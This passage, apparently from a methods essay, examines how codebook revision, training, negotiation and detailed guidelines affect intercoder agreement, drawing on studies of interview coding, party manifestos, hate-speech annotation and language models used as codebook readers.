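The Zimbabwe team's list of codes had almost certainly changed as well by the ninth round, because no single list of 100 codes or fewer can produce both 38.5% and 90.3%. Coders normally merge, split and delete codes during refinement, but doing so can change the share that pass. If 10 of 26 codes pass and the team deletes ten of the failures, the share rises from 38.5% to 62.5% even if nobody changes a label.

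Hruschka and colleagues also found that coders agreed more easily when they had fewer codes to apply and shorter passages to read. A coder with dozens of codes in mind will forget some, and a page-long answer offers many places to spot or miss a theme. *Taming our wild data* (van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues, 2024), a guide to coding natural language, gives an example of how much agreement can fall as the number of categories grows. Researchers labelled how clauses in several languages relate to each other. They agreed on more than 90% of cases with four broad categories, on 60 to 72% when they subdivided these, and on 39 to 53% at the finest level.

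A team can therefore raise agreement by merging codes without making any definition clearer. Sometimes this loses nothing, as in a study of television commercials, described by van Enschot and colleagues, where researchers merged two ways of explaining a figure of speech because both counted as explicit explanations. But if evaluators merged "overcautious" and "inaccurate" into "poor reply," kappa would probably also rise, and they could no longer tell a model that refuses too much from one that gets its facts wrong.

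### Clearer definitions or interpretive convergence

Hruschka and colleagues offer two explanations for their gains in agreement. The revised definitions may have been clearer, so that anyone who read them would apply the codes more consistently. Or the coders may have built up a shared understanding through discussion, which is called interpretive convergence.

Suppose two coders disagree over whether "I trust my partner" is a reason for not using condoms or a description of the relationship. They talk for ten minutes, agree to count it as a reason, and write in the codebook that statements of trust count as reasons when the speaker is explaining a decision. They also remember the speaker's tone, the three similar answers they compared it with, and the exception they nearly made. When a new answer mentions trust, both coders draw on the whole conversation, but an outsider has only the written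 rule.

The Los Angeles coders recoded the same texts in later rounds, which makes the two explanations especially hard to separate. By the eighth round, they had already argued over many of these passages. They could agree on a difficult answer because the new rule covered it, because they had developed similar habits, or because they remembered what they had decided before. Using new texts would have ruled out memory as an explanation, but not similar habits.

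Hruschka and colleagues proposed giving the final codebook to a second team that had taken no part in the discussions, then comparing the level of agreement within that team to the first team's. Comparing labels between the teams is also worthwhile, since the second team could agree among themselves on a different reading of the codebook.

Convergence between coders may not always be a fault. If the same two people code all the interviews, their unwritten understanding may make the data more consistent than the codebook alone could. It becomes a problem when other researchers try to repeat the study, or when a company trains two people for a month and then sends their rubric to 200 contractors.

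### What coders learn in training

Bernts and Hak (1993), in *Codeertraining*, examined five transcript excerpts of a researcher training two coders to classify answers to open-ended questions. The excerpts suggested that, besides the coding scheme and the ideas behind it, the coders were picking up practical rules that did not appear in the instructions or follow from them. Methodologists usually assume that training works by communicating the scheme and its underlying ideas.

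A trainer who keeps accepting one sort of answer teaches the coders to give it, whether or not the codebook supports it. This has been called socialisation, as when a new employee learns how an office really handles its paperwork. Agreement then rises because both coders make the same choice, but the increase may be an artifact of the training.

Five excerpts can show that coders learn unwritten rules, but not how much of a rise in kappa comes from those rules. Bernts and Hak concluded that researchers should control training more strictly. At a minimum, that means recording the sessions and comparing the trainer's instructions with the codebook. If a ruling appears only in the recording, the team can then add it to the codebook, or withdraw it if it has no good justification.

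Socialisation is also a problem for validity. Van Enschot and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a strong positive correlation between training and agreement, particularly when training was intensive. They ask whether heavily trained coders are still studying the original phenomenon or have learned "some kind of superficial 'trick'". Coders trained to identify irony, for instance, might learn that their trainer nearly always accepts a sentence with an exclamation mark as ironic.

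### Agreement by negotiation

Campbell and colleagues documented a project in which revising the codebook stopped helping. They had interviewed 101 people at think tanks and government research units about economic policy advice. The lead researcher knew the subject well, and the other coder was an undergraduate assistant.

Campbell and colleagues first found that their coders could not agree where a relevant passage began and ended. One would mark a single paragraph while the other included two or three more for background. The lead researcher therefore coded each transcript first, removed the codes but left the brackets around the passages, and gave that version to the assistant. This helped, though the assistant could also tell from the brackets that a passage contained something worth coding. Campbell and colleagues considered this risk small because the coders had mostly disagreed about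 how much text to include and seldom about which code fitted.

The researchers made the definitions more precise and concrete over successive rounds, using a different transcript in each, 11 in all. The final scheme had 60 codes, nine broad and 51 more detailed. They also divided the scheme in half and went through each transcript twice, so that the coders had fewer codes to remember at a time. Even so, agreement levelled off at 54% for all codes and 65% for the broad ones.

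These percentages are less bad than they look. For each code, Campbell and colleagues counted only the passages to which at least one coder had applied it, so the many passages where both left it out did not count as agreement. They made no correction for chance, reasoning that chance matches are rare with so many codes. They also rejected Krippendorff's alpha, partly because they mistakenly believed it assumes that all codes are equally likely. Alpha estimates chance agreement from how often the coders used each label.

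The two coders then labelled another transcript separately and negotiated their differences. Agreement rose from 54% to 96% for all codes, and to 97% for the broad ones. Negotiation settled 91% of their disagreements, or 42 of the missing 46 points, so it accounts for the whole rise from 54% and the definitions contributed nothing to it.

When the coders settled a disagreement, the assistant gave way 69% of the time and the lead researcher 31%. This could be because the lead researcher knew more about economic policy, but a student may also defer to a professor out of respect or intimidation. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably impossible to know which. They discussed the question together and decided that the relationship had caused no serious problem, noting that the lead researcher had often given way and that 9% of disagreements stayed unresolved. This is some reassurance,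 but a student who doesn't feel free to contradict a professor may not say so when discussing it with that professor.

Campbell and colleagues call the negotiated 96% "intercoder agreement" and reserve "reliability" for coders who work in isolation, much as Krippendorff requires. But they go too far in inferring that a knowledgeable coder can be reasonably confident of matching equally knowledgeable coders. Nobody with the lead researcher's knowledge coded the transcripts separately, so the 54% might reflect the assistant's inexperience, as the researchers suspected, or codes that two experts would also have applied differently.

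The same procedure is common in AI evaluation, where two raters label a set of replies, discuss the ones they disagreed on and publish a consensus label. The consensus may well be better than either rater's first attempt. But near-perfect agreement after the discussion shows only that the raters resolved their disagreements, so readers need the agreement figure from before the discussion.

### Disagreement that survives a good codebook

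Van Enschot and colleagues, who between them have coded irony, metaphor and literary criticism, report that coders can still disagree after extensive training with a tested and adapted codebook, even when there are few categories and the coders are experts. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from slips and some from ambiguity in the language itself.

Their example of sarcasm shows what can go wrong when researchers insist on removing guesswork from coding. "Gerald Ford was a great president. Yeah right" is probably sarcastic if a Democrat says it, but a Republican may mean it literally. Researchers who code sarcasm by looking for phrases such as "yeah right" can get very high agreement because they don't have to guess what the speaker meant, but they miss sarcasm that comes without such a phrase. Telling the coders who was speaking might have helped them agree on the original question.

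In a comparison of spelling tests, coders agreed on 100% of the spelling errors in children's dictations, where the coders knew which word the child was supposed to write. But the number of errors a child made in dictation had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.17 with the number in the child's own compositions. When children write for themselves, they can avoid difficult words, and they pay more attention to what they want to say. Dictation is a good test of whether a child can spell particular words but a poor guide to how well the child spells in ordinary writing, and measuring agreement between coders would not have revealed this.

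van Enschot and colleagues describe a way to work with labels that remain unreliable. A researcher studying intensified language, such as "incredibly good", first analysed only the cases on which both coders agreed. Those are likely to be the easy cases, so the researcher repeated the analysis on each coder's full set of labels and drew firm conclusions only where all the results pointed the same way. AI evaluators could do this when they compare two models. If one model comes out as more harmful under every rater's reading of "harmful", the raters' disagreement does not affect the ranking.

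### From −0.08 to 0.71

*COBIAS* (Govil, Jain and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the stereotyped sentences used to test language models for bias contain enough context. A language model inserted blanks into the sentences where someone could add information, and annotators judged, yes or no, whether the blanks were in suitable places. Agreement among the first three annotators was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. The researchers interviewed them and found that they had different ideas of what context is. A later measurement gave 0.71, which at first looks like a large improvement from clarifying the task.

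The interviews showed that the three annotators were applying different standards, a problem that a codebook can fix. Govil and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The bartender is an alcoholic." One annotator accepted a blank if the added words would describe a realistic situation, such as an underpaid bartender. Another required the expanded sentence to follow strictly from the original. The third accepted anything that left the sentence grammatical, and said yes to 95.8% of the items. A rule stating which standard to use might have brought their answers much closer together.

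But the 0.71 comes from two new annotators, not those three people. The researchers gave the new pair only a sample of the data and used a different statistic.

| | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Three, with academic, management and computational linguistics backgrounds | Two new ones, both working in human-computer interaction |
| Task | Yes or no: are the blanks suitable for adding context? | The same |
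| Items | A stratified sample of the 3,614 sentences they labelled | A stratified sample of the smaller set they labelled |
| Statistic | Fleiss' kappa | Cohen's kappa |
| Result | −0.08 | 0.71 |

The change of statistic explains little. On the full set, the first three annotators were unanimous on 836 sentences and split two to one on 2,778, so 48.8% of their paired judgements matched. They said yes 60.9% of the time overall, which makes chance agreement 52.4% and Fleiss' kappa −0.08, the same as the published figure for the stratified sample. Basing chance agreement on each annotator's own rate of yes answers, as Cohen's kappa does, gives a kappa of about 0.05 if the two stricter annotators said yes equally often, and a somewhat higher value, though still far below 0.71, if they didn't.

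Govil and colleagues stratified the sample for both measurements, so stratifying can't explain the gap either, though the two samples may not have been equally hard. They attribute the higher agreement to the choice of new annotators, who shared a background in computer science. The new pair went through a similar calibration process to the first group, so better instructions are not the obvious explanation.

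A shared background did not guarantee agreement elsewhere in the project. The researchers themselves produced three sets of ratings, scoring 500 sentences from 1 to 5 for whether they had enough context, and alpha was only 0.18. This question was different and probably harder, but few people could have known the concept better. Govil and colleagues took the low alpha as a sign that their own biases had not influenced the ratings. It could equally mean that "sufficient context" was still too vague to rate consistently.

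The higher kappa is also weak evidence of how reliable the released dataset is. The dataset contains 2,291 sentences, exactly the number for which at least two of the first three annotators said yes, so its labels appear to rest mainly on the votes of those three, whose kappa was −0.08. Someone who reads only that agreement rose to 0.71 might therefore overestimate the labels' reliability.

### What two measurements cannot show

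A before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of practice. Coders improve as they get to know the material and learn which mistakes their colleagues tend to make. A control team would have to code and discuss the same texts using the original codebook. None of these projects had one, so their results don't show how much agreement would have risen without the revisions.

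Teams usually revise until agreement passes a threshold and then report the round that passed, which also distorts the final figure. Suppose a codebook never improves but has a 20% chance of passing on any new batch because some batches are easier. A team that tries up to eight batches has an 83% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁸). Campbell and colleagues found some of their transcripts easier to code because the speaker was more coherent, and they advise testing a scheme on more than one transcript before accepting it. Recoding the same texts, as in Los Angeles, keeps the difficulty constant but lets coders remember their earlier decisions.

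The gains in the HIV studies are probably too large and too gradual to be due to luck alone. They are good evidence that two people who start far apart can learn to label interviews alike, but they do not show whether a third person could do it from the codebook. A higher kappa also cannot show that the final labels are closer to what the interviewees meant, because checking that would have required going back and asking them.

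## Tests with coders who did not write the rules

Hruschka and colleagues proposed testing a codebook with coders from outside the original team, and one recent codebook did badly on that test. The codebook sorts statements about European Council summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares credit, shifts blame or only describes the outcome. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, report that the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and refinement, while independent coders using the published codebook reached about 0.43. The two groups may not have labelled the same texts, so a harder sample could explain part of the gap. But the independent coders had some help, because they first labelled 20 texts and reconciled their differences, according to Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*.

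Tai and Li found a contradiction in the codebook that could cause such disagreement. Its entry for descriptive statements covered claims that Europe "must" or "should" do something, but elsewhere the guidance let coders recognise credit for future actions as well as past ones. If a minister says that Europe should adopt the plan her government drafted, the statement is descriptive under the first rule but a claim of credit under the second. The original team may have settled such cases in training, but coders from outside the team have to guess which rule applies.

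Outsiders can't attempt the test without the codebook, and researchers often don't publish it. Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, examined 200 psychology articles in which people had coded open-ended material such as interviews. Only 36% supplied a coding manual, and only 23% supplied one with enough detail. The kappas for these judgements ranged from 0.86 to 1, but the two coders had drafted the scheme themselves, so it still needs to be tested with outside coders.

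### The manifesto project

Researchers in the Manifesto Project have collected parties' election programmes since 1979. Coders split each programme into short statements and put every statement into one category, and political scientists use the totals to estimate parties' positions. According to the project's handbook, *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002), the researchers developing the scheme initially collected the data themselves and relied on intensive group discussions to keep it reliable. In the project's second phase, which began in 1989, they hired coders, who train with the handbook and a reliability test printed in it.

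Almost every manifesto had only one coder, so the published data could not show how often a second coder would have disagreed with the first. For *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) therefore asked trained coders to label sample manifestos again and compared their labels with the project's master codings. Benoit (2011) describes the test further in *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides. The project had trained the coders, who took the test online. Seventeen coded a British text and 12 coded a New Zealand one, both already divided into statements.

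The slides also show how fine the distinctions are. The master coding of a New Zealand manifesto assigns "People without jobs represent waste of productive effort" to productivity. Later in the same sentence, it assigns the party's support for full employment to economic goals and its support for "the dignity of labour" to labour groups. The next sentence, which rejects unemployment as a tool of economic management, also goes to labour groups, though a careful coder could easily have chosen economic goals.

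Mikhaylov and colleagues concluded that misclassification was serious and systemic, and that the project should simplify its scheme significantly. The errors also affected the left-right scale, which subtracts the percentage of left-wing statements from the percentage of right-wing ones. For one test text in Benoit's slides, the master coding gives a score of 25.2, which would make the party look clearly right-wing, while the median coder's score of 5.96 would put it close to the centre.

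The testers had advantages over ordinary newcomers: they were trained, they did not have to divide the text, and the coding instructions used that text as an example. But they were volunteers and may have taken less care than they would over paid work. Their codings were compared with a master coding, which measures accuracy in Krippendorff's sense, so they could have agreed with one another and still differed from the master. The shift towards the centre doesn't show whether they shared a different reading, because random mistakes also move an extreme score inwards. Putting a right-wing statement in the wrong category can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

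The project's main safeguard was training, which it checked by having each coder label a training document. But the reliability figure in the dataset, as Benoit describes it, is a correlation between the coder's category percentages and those of the master coding. If a coder assigns full employment to labour groups and the sentence about unemployment to economic goals, both labels differ from the master coding, but the totals are the same, so the correlation does not change.

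Training can still be a legitimate part of the method if every coder learns the scheme from the same documented course, since another team could then use both the course and the handbook to produce data. But the tests by Mikhaylov and colleagues are evidence against even that combination, because their coders had taken the training.

### Comparisons across projects

In *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, Bayerl and Paul (2011) looked for causes of agreement by reviewing 587 publications on labelling language. They found three fields with enough data to compare: choosing which sense of a word a writer meant, marking stress and intonation in speech, and transcribing speech sounds. In their meta-analysis, 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies averaged 81% and ranged from 13% to 100%.

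They recorded the eight factors that most studies reported: the field, the number of coders, their training and expertise, the language, the number of categories, the purpose of measuring agreement and the method of calculation. They classed training as intensive if it lasted two days or more, or if a study used a description such as "well-trained annotators", and as light if it lasted one day or less.

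| Factor | Average agreement | Percentages (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive training | 86% | 28 (5) |
| Light training | 75% | 40 (7) |
| No training | 70% | 32 (11) |
| Experts only | 81% | 132 (36) |
| Novices only | 81% | 50 (18) |
| Experts and novices mixed | 78% | 27 (6) |
| Average over pairs of coders | 81% | 151 (78) |
| Majority must agree | 84% | 5 (2) |
| All coders must agree | 62% | 24 (13) |

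The last three rows reflect a difference in how agreement is calculated. Suppose three coders give yes-or-no labels and are unanimous on half the items but split two to one on the rest. Agreement is 50% if all three labels must match, 67% if it is averaged over pairs of coders, and 100% if two matching labels are enough.

Schemes with more categories had lower agreement. The text of Bayerl and Paul's paper gives a standardised coefficient of −0.28. The results table swaps this figure with the −0.09 for the number of coders, but the sample sizes support the text. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because coders match by chance less often when there are more labels. Bayerl and Paul had too few kappas to repeat the analysis with a correction for chance.

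Expertise made no difference overall, but in the studies of stress and intonation, experts agreed with one another 87% of the time, as did novices, while mixed groups agreed 78% of the time. Each group seems to have labeled consistently, but differently from the other, which is a reason to compare labels between teams as well as within them.

The evidence that training improves agreement is weaker than it seems. The figure for intensive training comes from only five studies. Training also varied by field. Among the agreement percentages with information on training, 83% of those for word senses came from untrained coders, compared with 12% of those for stress and intonation, where agreement was higher on average anyway. The gap between trained and untrained coders persisted within the two speech fields. In phonetic transcription, agreement was 78% with intensive training and 26% with none,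 but the share of untrained cases implies that the 26% is based on just three percentages.

None of the eight factors measures how clear the codebook was or how often it had been revised. A well-funded project may train its coders for a week, write better definitions and choose easier material, and the meta-analysis would attribute the effect of all three to the training. Even perfect data on codebook quality would not solve this problem, because a correlation across projects compares different people doing different tasks.

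Published agreement also depends on when researchers stop trying to improve it. Bayerl and Paul found that agreement averaged 86% in studies that needed labels for automatic systems and 74% in studies of reliability itself. They suggested that accepted standards influence how much effort teams put in. In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) warn that researchers can severely bias their final estimates if they improve the coding until it passes a threshold and then ignore the remaining disagreements.

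### An old and a new codebook for newcomers

Nakamura and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the written rules. They used a task from a study of international crises, in which coders decide whether a text concerns an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote a second codebook for it with clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. When the three researchers recoded the same 100 texts, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They had developed the new rules and already seen the texts, so this result has the same weaknesses as the before-and-after records.

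They also recruited 165 crowd workers and randomly assigned each one to one of 15 tasks, or about 11 workers per task. One task used the old codebook and another used the new one. Workers on these two tasks labelled the same 20 texts, half chosen because language models disagreed about them most and half because models disagreed about them least.

Disagreement among the workers, measured by Gini impurity, fell from 0.42 to 0.29. Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of workers who say yes to a text. It is roughly the probability that two randomly chosen workers give different answers. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 0.03 to 0.23, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but neither discussion nor easier texts can explain it.

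It is less clear whether the workers learned the researchers' reading of the rules. Their agreement with the researchers rose only from 60% to 66%, and the interval for that change includes zero. Gini impurity is also not corrected for chance, so it would fall if the new rules made one answer rarer. The experiment is good evidence that better instructions can help outside coders agree with one another, at least for one codebook and 20 texts.

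Even specialists can still disagree about how to apply a codebook to borderline cases. Nakamura and colleagues asked political scientists to code texts from two other tasks in their own fields. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed.

Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, had many non-experts read political texts and obtained results comparable to those of experts. That is useful for estimating a party's position, but it is weak evidence of how clearly the rules are written, because a crowd can produce a good average even if its members often disagree with each other.

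### Language models as newcomers

A language model given a codebook in its prompt has not taken part in the coders' discussions. Unless its training data included the published labels, it has to rely on the prompt and what it learned about the words in training. If it labels each text in a separate prompt, it also can't improve with practice or use its earlier decisions. Researchers can test twenty versions of a codebook on it in an afternoon.

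In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) set out a way to run such tests. They collected codebooks for protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos, and rewrote them in a standard format with separate definitions, clarifications and examples. They then used F1 to compare the models' labels with those of the original human coders. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of the label that match the human coders' with the share of the human coders' uses that the model finds. A perfect F1 is 1.

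The format alone raised F1 on protests from 0.48 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.51 to 0.65 for another. On manifestos, with 142 categories, it barely helped, and no score exceeded 0.21.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the Pakistan codebook. The model Mistral-7B scored 0.53 with the whole codebook, 0.29 with only the category names, and 0.20 with names and definitions. Both reduced prompts lacked the reminder of how to format an answer, which may have lowered their scores, but that doesn't explain why the score fell when definitions were added to the names.

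Further training on about 21,000 human-coded news reports then raised the same model's score from 0.53 to 0.82 with the codebook unchanged. This resembles what happens to human coders in training. The examples may have taught the model to follow the rules properly or to copy habits of the original coders that were never in the rules, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. Both models were small and now look dated, so the tests have more lasting value than the scores.

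Tai and Li used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to find faults in the codebook. They looked for categories where the model's labels often differed from the human labels, then read five to ten cases of each pattern of disagreement to decide whether the model, the codebook or the human label was wrong. They rewrote a rule only if most of those cases showed the same defect, and tested the new wording on fresh texts.

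In the Pakistan codebook, a clarification let coders record an assassination whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds, so the model applied the label to unexplained killings that the human coders had put under "other". Tai and Li added a requirement that the report indicate deliberate targeting, and specified when to use "other". On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. F1 for riots also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although that entry was unchanged.

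They did not reword another weak category. The human coders had labeled near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants. New wording could make future coders consistent, but their labels would still differ from some of the original ones.

These results support the view that clearer rules help readers who know nothing of the original discussions, though the gains were modest and depended on the reader. The changes to the Pakistan codebook also helped a second model, Gemma-4-31B. The equivalent repair to the summit codebook helped Llama but did not bring Gemma the same gains on new texts. A different repair, designed around Gemma's mistakes, raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029, so a change that helps one reader can evidently hinder another. Higher F1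 also means only that the model reproduces the human labels better, and Tai and Li note that independent human coders would provide a stronger test of the revised rules.

Nakamura and colleagues tested their old and new crisis codebooks on 13 models. With the new codebook, several recent models agreed with the researchers at an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64, about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. Two small models did worse with the new codebook than with the old one, possibly because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply. The gains overstate how much the models' own labels improved, because the researchers had also relabelled the texts. A model could agree better with the more consistent human labels without changing any of its answers.

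### The ordinary meaning of a label

A model may get many labels right without using the codebook's definitions, because it has learned the everyday meaning of words like "protest" from news stories. But Halterman and Keith point out that one research project counts rallies in support of a person or policy as protests while another excludes them. A model that relies on the everyday meaning will give both projects the same labels, and these will agree well with the labels of whichever project's definition is closer to that meaning.

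Halterman and Keith tested whether models follow a codebook's definitions by replacing category names with meaningless ones, or by swapping them so that each name had another category's definition. Neither change should affect a reader who follows the definitions, but the models' scores fell. In another test, they added a rule that a category did not apply if the text mentioned an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to some texts. The models rarely gave the right answer in all four combinations, with and without the rule and with and without the sentence. One model also labelled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the manifesto codebook explicitly excluded education from that category.

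Newer results are mixed. When Tai and Li hid the category names in the summit codebook, Llama's performance changed little, which suggests that it was using the definitions. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) found that adding explanations and coding rules to category names substantially improved classification of political events, but cautions that a better score does not prove that a model is applying the rules.

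Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied the word "toxic", which different datasets define as anything from attacks on protected groups to disruptive behaviour in games. They asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar each explanation was to a dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to label that dataset more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41). Supplying definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes the models made when given only the task name.

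On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so the 34.8% means that the models kept their first answer in about two-thirds of these cases. Some of those answers may have been correct, if the human label was wrong. Definitions did have some effect. When Casanova and colleagues supplied one from the wrong dataset, the models' answers shifted systematically, and their stated confidence did not fall. None of the nine was a recent frontier model, so current systems may be easier to steer.

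Like models, human newcomers bring their own idea of toxicity to a task. An evaluator can hide the term from a model and check whether its ratings change, but this is much harder with a person who has guessed what the study is about.

### Models that learned from the same material

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence for a codebook than agreement between two people who did not write it. Developers train models on overlapping web text and then adjust them with human ratings, so two models may have learned much the same idea of "protest". If a codebook excludes supportive rallies and both models count them anyway, they will agree perfectly on those texts without applying the rule. Similarly, if automated judges share assumptions about a type of user, telling them who the user is can raise their agreement without them applying the codebook.

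Nakamura and colleagues offer some evidence that the readings models share resemble human ones. In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, the models matched one researcher about 89% of the time on texts where the other two agreed, and 66% where those two differed. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the researchers. But people and models learn the ordinary meanings of words from much the same culture, so they can match on easy texts without needing the codebook.

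Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement for finding faults in a codebook. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes using it to choose which cases experts examine during revision. This saves effort but misses any rule that all the models misread in the same way, so Nakamura and colleagues also have people code a random sample.

Researchers can test what the written rules contribute by giving the same models only the category names. If two models agree at a kappa of 0.75 with the names alone and 0.80 with the full codebook, the rules have added little agreement, although they may have changed which labels the models agree on. Researchers can check for such a change by comparing both sets of labels with those of people who applied the full codebook.

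## Randomised experiments on labelling instructions

With both of Nakamura and colleagues' codebooks, newcomers had to apply a category that researchers had defined. In many rating tasks, people instead give their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call instructions descriptive if raters are asked for their own view and prescriptive if they are asked to apply a stated standard. For example, "Do you find this reply overcautious?" is descriptive, while "Does this reply meet the definition of 'overcautious' given below?" is prescriptive.

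A company that wants to know how users feel about refusals needs descriptive labels, while one that is training a model to follow its refusal policy needs prescriptive ones. With prescriptive labels, a split vote is a sign that someone misapplied the written policy or that the policy has a gap. With descriptive labels, which record raters' opinions, the split may be what the researchers wanted to capture, and kappa measures at most how subjective the task is. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets fall in between, with a vague definition and no statement of whose view counts, so nobody can tell opinions from mistakes.

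People asked for their opinions do not always disagree. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 108 people in the United States used their own values to rate how harmful 150 prompts were. Prompts chosen as clearly harmful averaged 92 on the rating scale, and those chosen as clearly benign averaged 7. To test how instructions affect ratings, researchers need prompts that are harder to judge.

### Three sets of instructions for 200 posts

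Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the UK to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | A request for the rater's own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, such as women, or its members for belonging to it | 72.5% | 0.15 |
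| Detailed guidelines | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A link to full criteria, and a request to disregard personal feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The rise to 0.78 reflects less disagreement between raters, not one label becoming rarer. If the percentages are averages over pairs of raters, the less common answer made up about 20% of the labels in the personal-view and short-definition groups and 17% in the detailed group, so chance agreement was similar in all three. The share of pairs who gave different answers fell from more than a quarter to about 6%.

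Replacing personal opinion with detailed guidelines changes both the question and the amount of guidance, so either could have caused the gain in agreement. The short-definition group helps separate the two. It got the new question and a short definition, but its raters agreed no more than people giving their opinions did. The posts that divided raters were also much the same in both groups. People told to apply criteria but given only one sentence of them seem to fall back on their own views.

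The comparison's one flaw is that only the detailed group was asked to disregard its feelings. That request may have helped a little, but it is unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 on its own, because raters who set their feelings aside still need something else to base their ratings on. A fourth group, given the short definition and the same request, would have isolated the request's effect.

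Interpretive convergence is unlikely to explain the difference. The workers had not written the guidelines, had no training sessions and labelled the posts separately, so they had no chance to develop a shared, unwritten understanding. Practice can't explain it either, because every group had the same amount. This result is stronger evidence that a written document can make strangers label alike than any of the before-and-after records.

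### What the 0.78 leaves open

The raters with detailed guidelines and the personal-view group answered different questions. Someone may find a vicious post about a football club's supporters hateful and still recognise that supporters are not a protected group. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a standard consistently, but it provides little evidence about whether "hateful" has a correct answer.

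Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, gives some idea of how much the answers to the two questions can differ. Hou took 400 tweets from the collection that Röttger and colleagues used. Two students who judged without rules whether each tweet was toxic or offensive had a kappa of 0.52. Two others followed rules under which a tweet is toxic only if it shows aggression and explicitly targets other people, and they had a kappa of 0.75. But kappa between a student with the rules and a student without them was only 0.29 to 0.40. If the rules had just helped students express the judgement they would have made anyway, these figures should have been at least 0.52.

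Hou did not assign the students at random. Both students who used the rules were trained linguists, while one of the others studied marketing, so their backgrounds may partly explain the rise in agreement from 0.52 to 0.75. Background is a poorer explanation for the mismatch between the two sets of labels, because the linguistics student who worked without rules also had agreement of only 0.39 and 0.40 with the two students who used them.

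Röttger and colleagues also chose posts that were likely to divide people, since each had split an earlier panel of three raters two to one. On an ordinary sample, with many obvious cases, the groups without detailed guidelines would probably have agreed more, leaving less room for the guidelines to improve agreement.

Finally, these posts were tweets written by people, in 140 characters or fewer. A rater can often tell from the text alone whom a tweet attacks, but may need facts about the user to judge a chatbot's reply.

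### A definition that did not raise agreement

In an earlier randomised experiment, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis to 56 people. They asked whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Twenty-five participants, chosen at random, saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition.

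Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for all three questions in both groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The two groups also ranked the tweets in nearly the same order. The share of people who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the groups.

The definition did change one set of answers, those about whether to ban a tweet. People who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who didn't. Those who saw it also gave the same answer about hate speech and about banning 96% of the time. Ross and colleagues infer that these participants partly aligned their opinions with the definition. A simpler reading is that the definition, which was Twitter's own list of things users may not do, in effect told participants that Twitter bans tweets that meet it.

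With only 20 tweets, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. But Röttger and colleagues' experiment had a similar result: people given a brief definition agreed with each other about as poorly as people given none.

### Detail, examples or topic

Topic doesn't explain why the detailed guidelines raised agreement and Twitter's rule didn't, since both experiments were about hate speech on Twitter. Refugees were a divisive subject in Germany, which may have kept agreement low, but Röttger and colleagues got agreement of both 0.15 and 0.78 on the same posts under different instructions.

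Detail is the better explanation, because short definitions leave so much undecided. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, list five matters that a definition of hate speech should settle or deliberately leave open:

- which groups count as targets
- whether attacks on a socially dominant group count
- whether it matters who is speaking
- how the message has to refer to the group
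- what effects it might have

Twitter's rule listed protected characteristics such as ethnicity, national origin and religion, but not refugee status. Participants had to decide whether an attack on refugees in general was an attack on their origin. The rule also covered only threats, direct attacks and the promotion of violence. Ross and colleagues mention the claim that "the refugees will live off our money". This claim is unfair and sweeping, but careful readers of the rule can still disagree about whether it is a direct attack.

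Knowing several such definitions doesn't help much either. When Ross and colleagues labelled tweets themselves, two researchers to a tweet, their alpha was 0.38.

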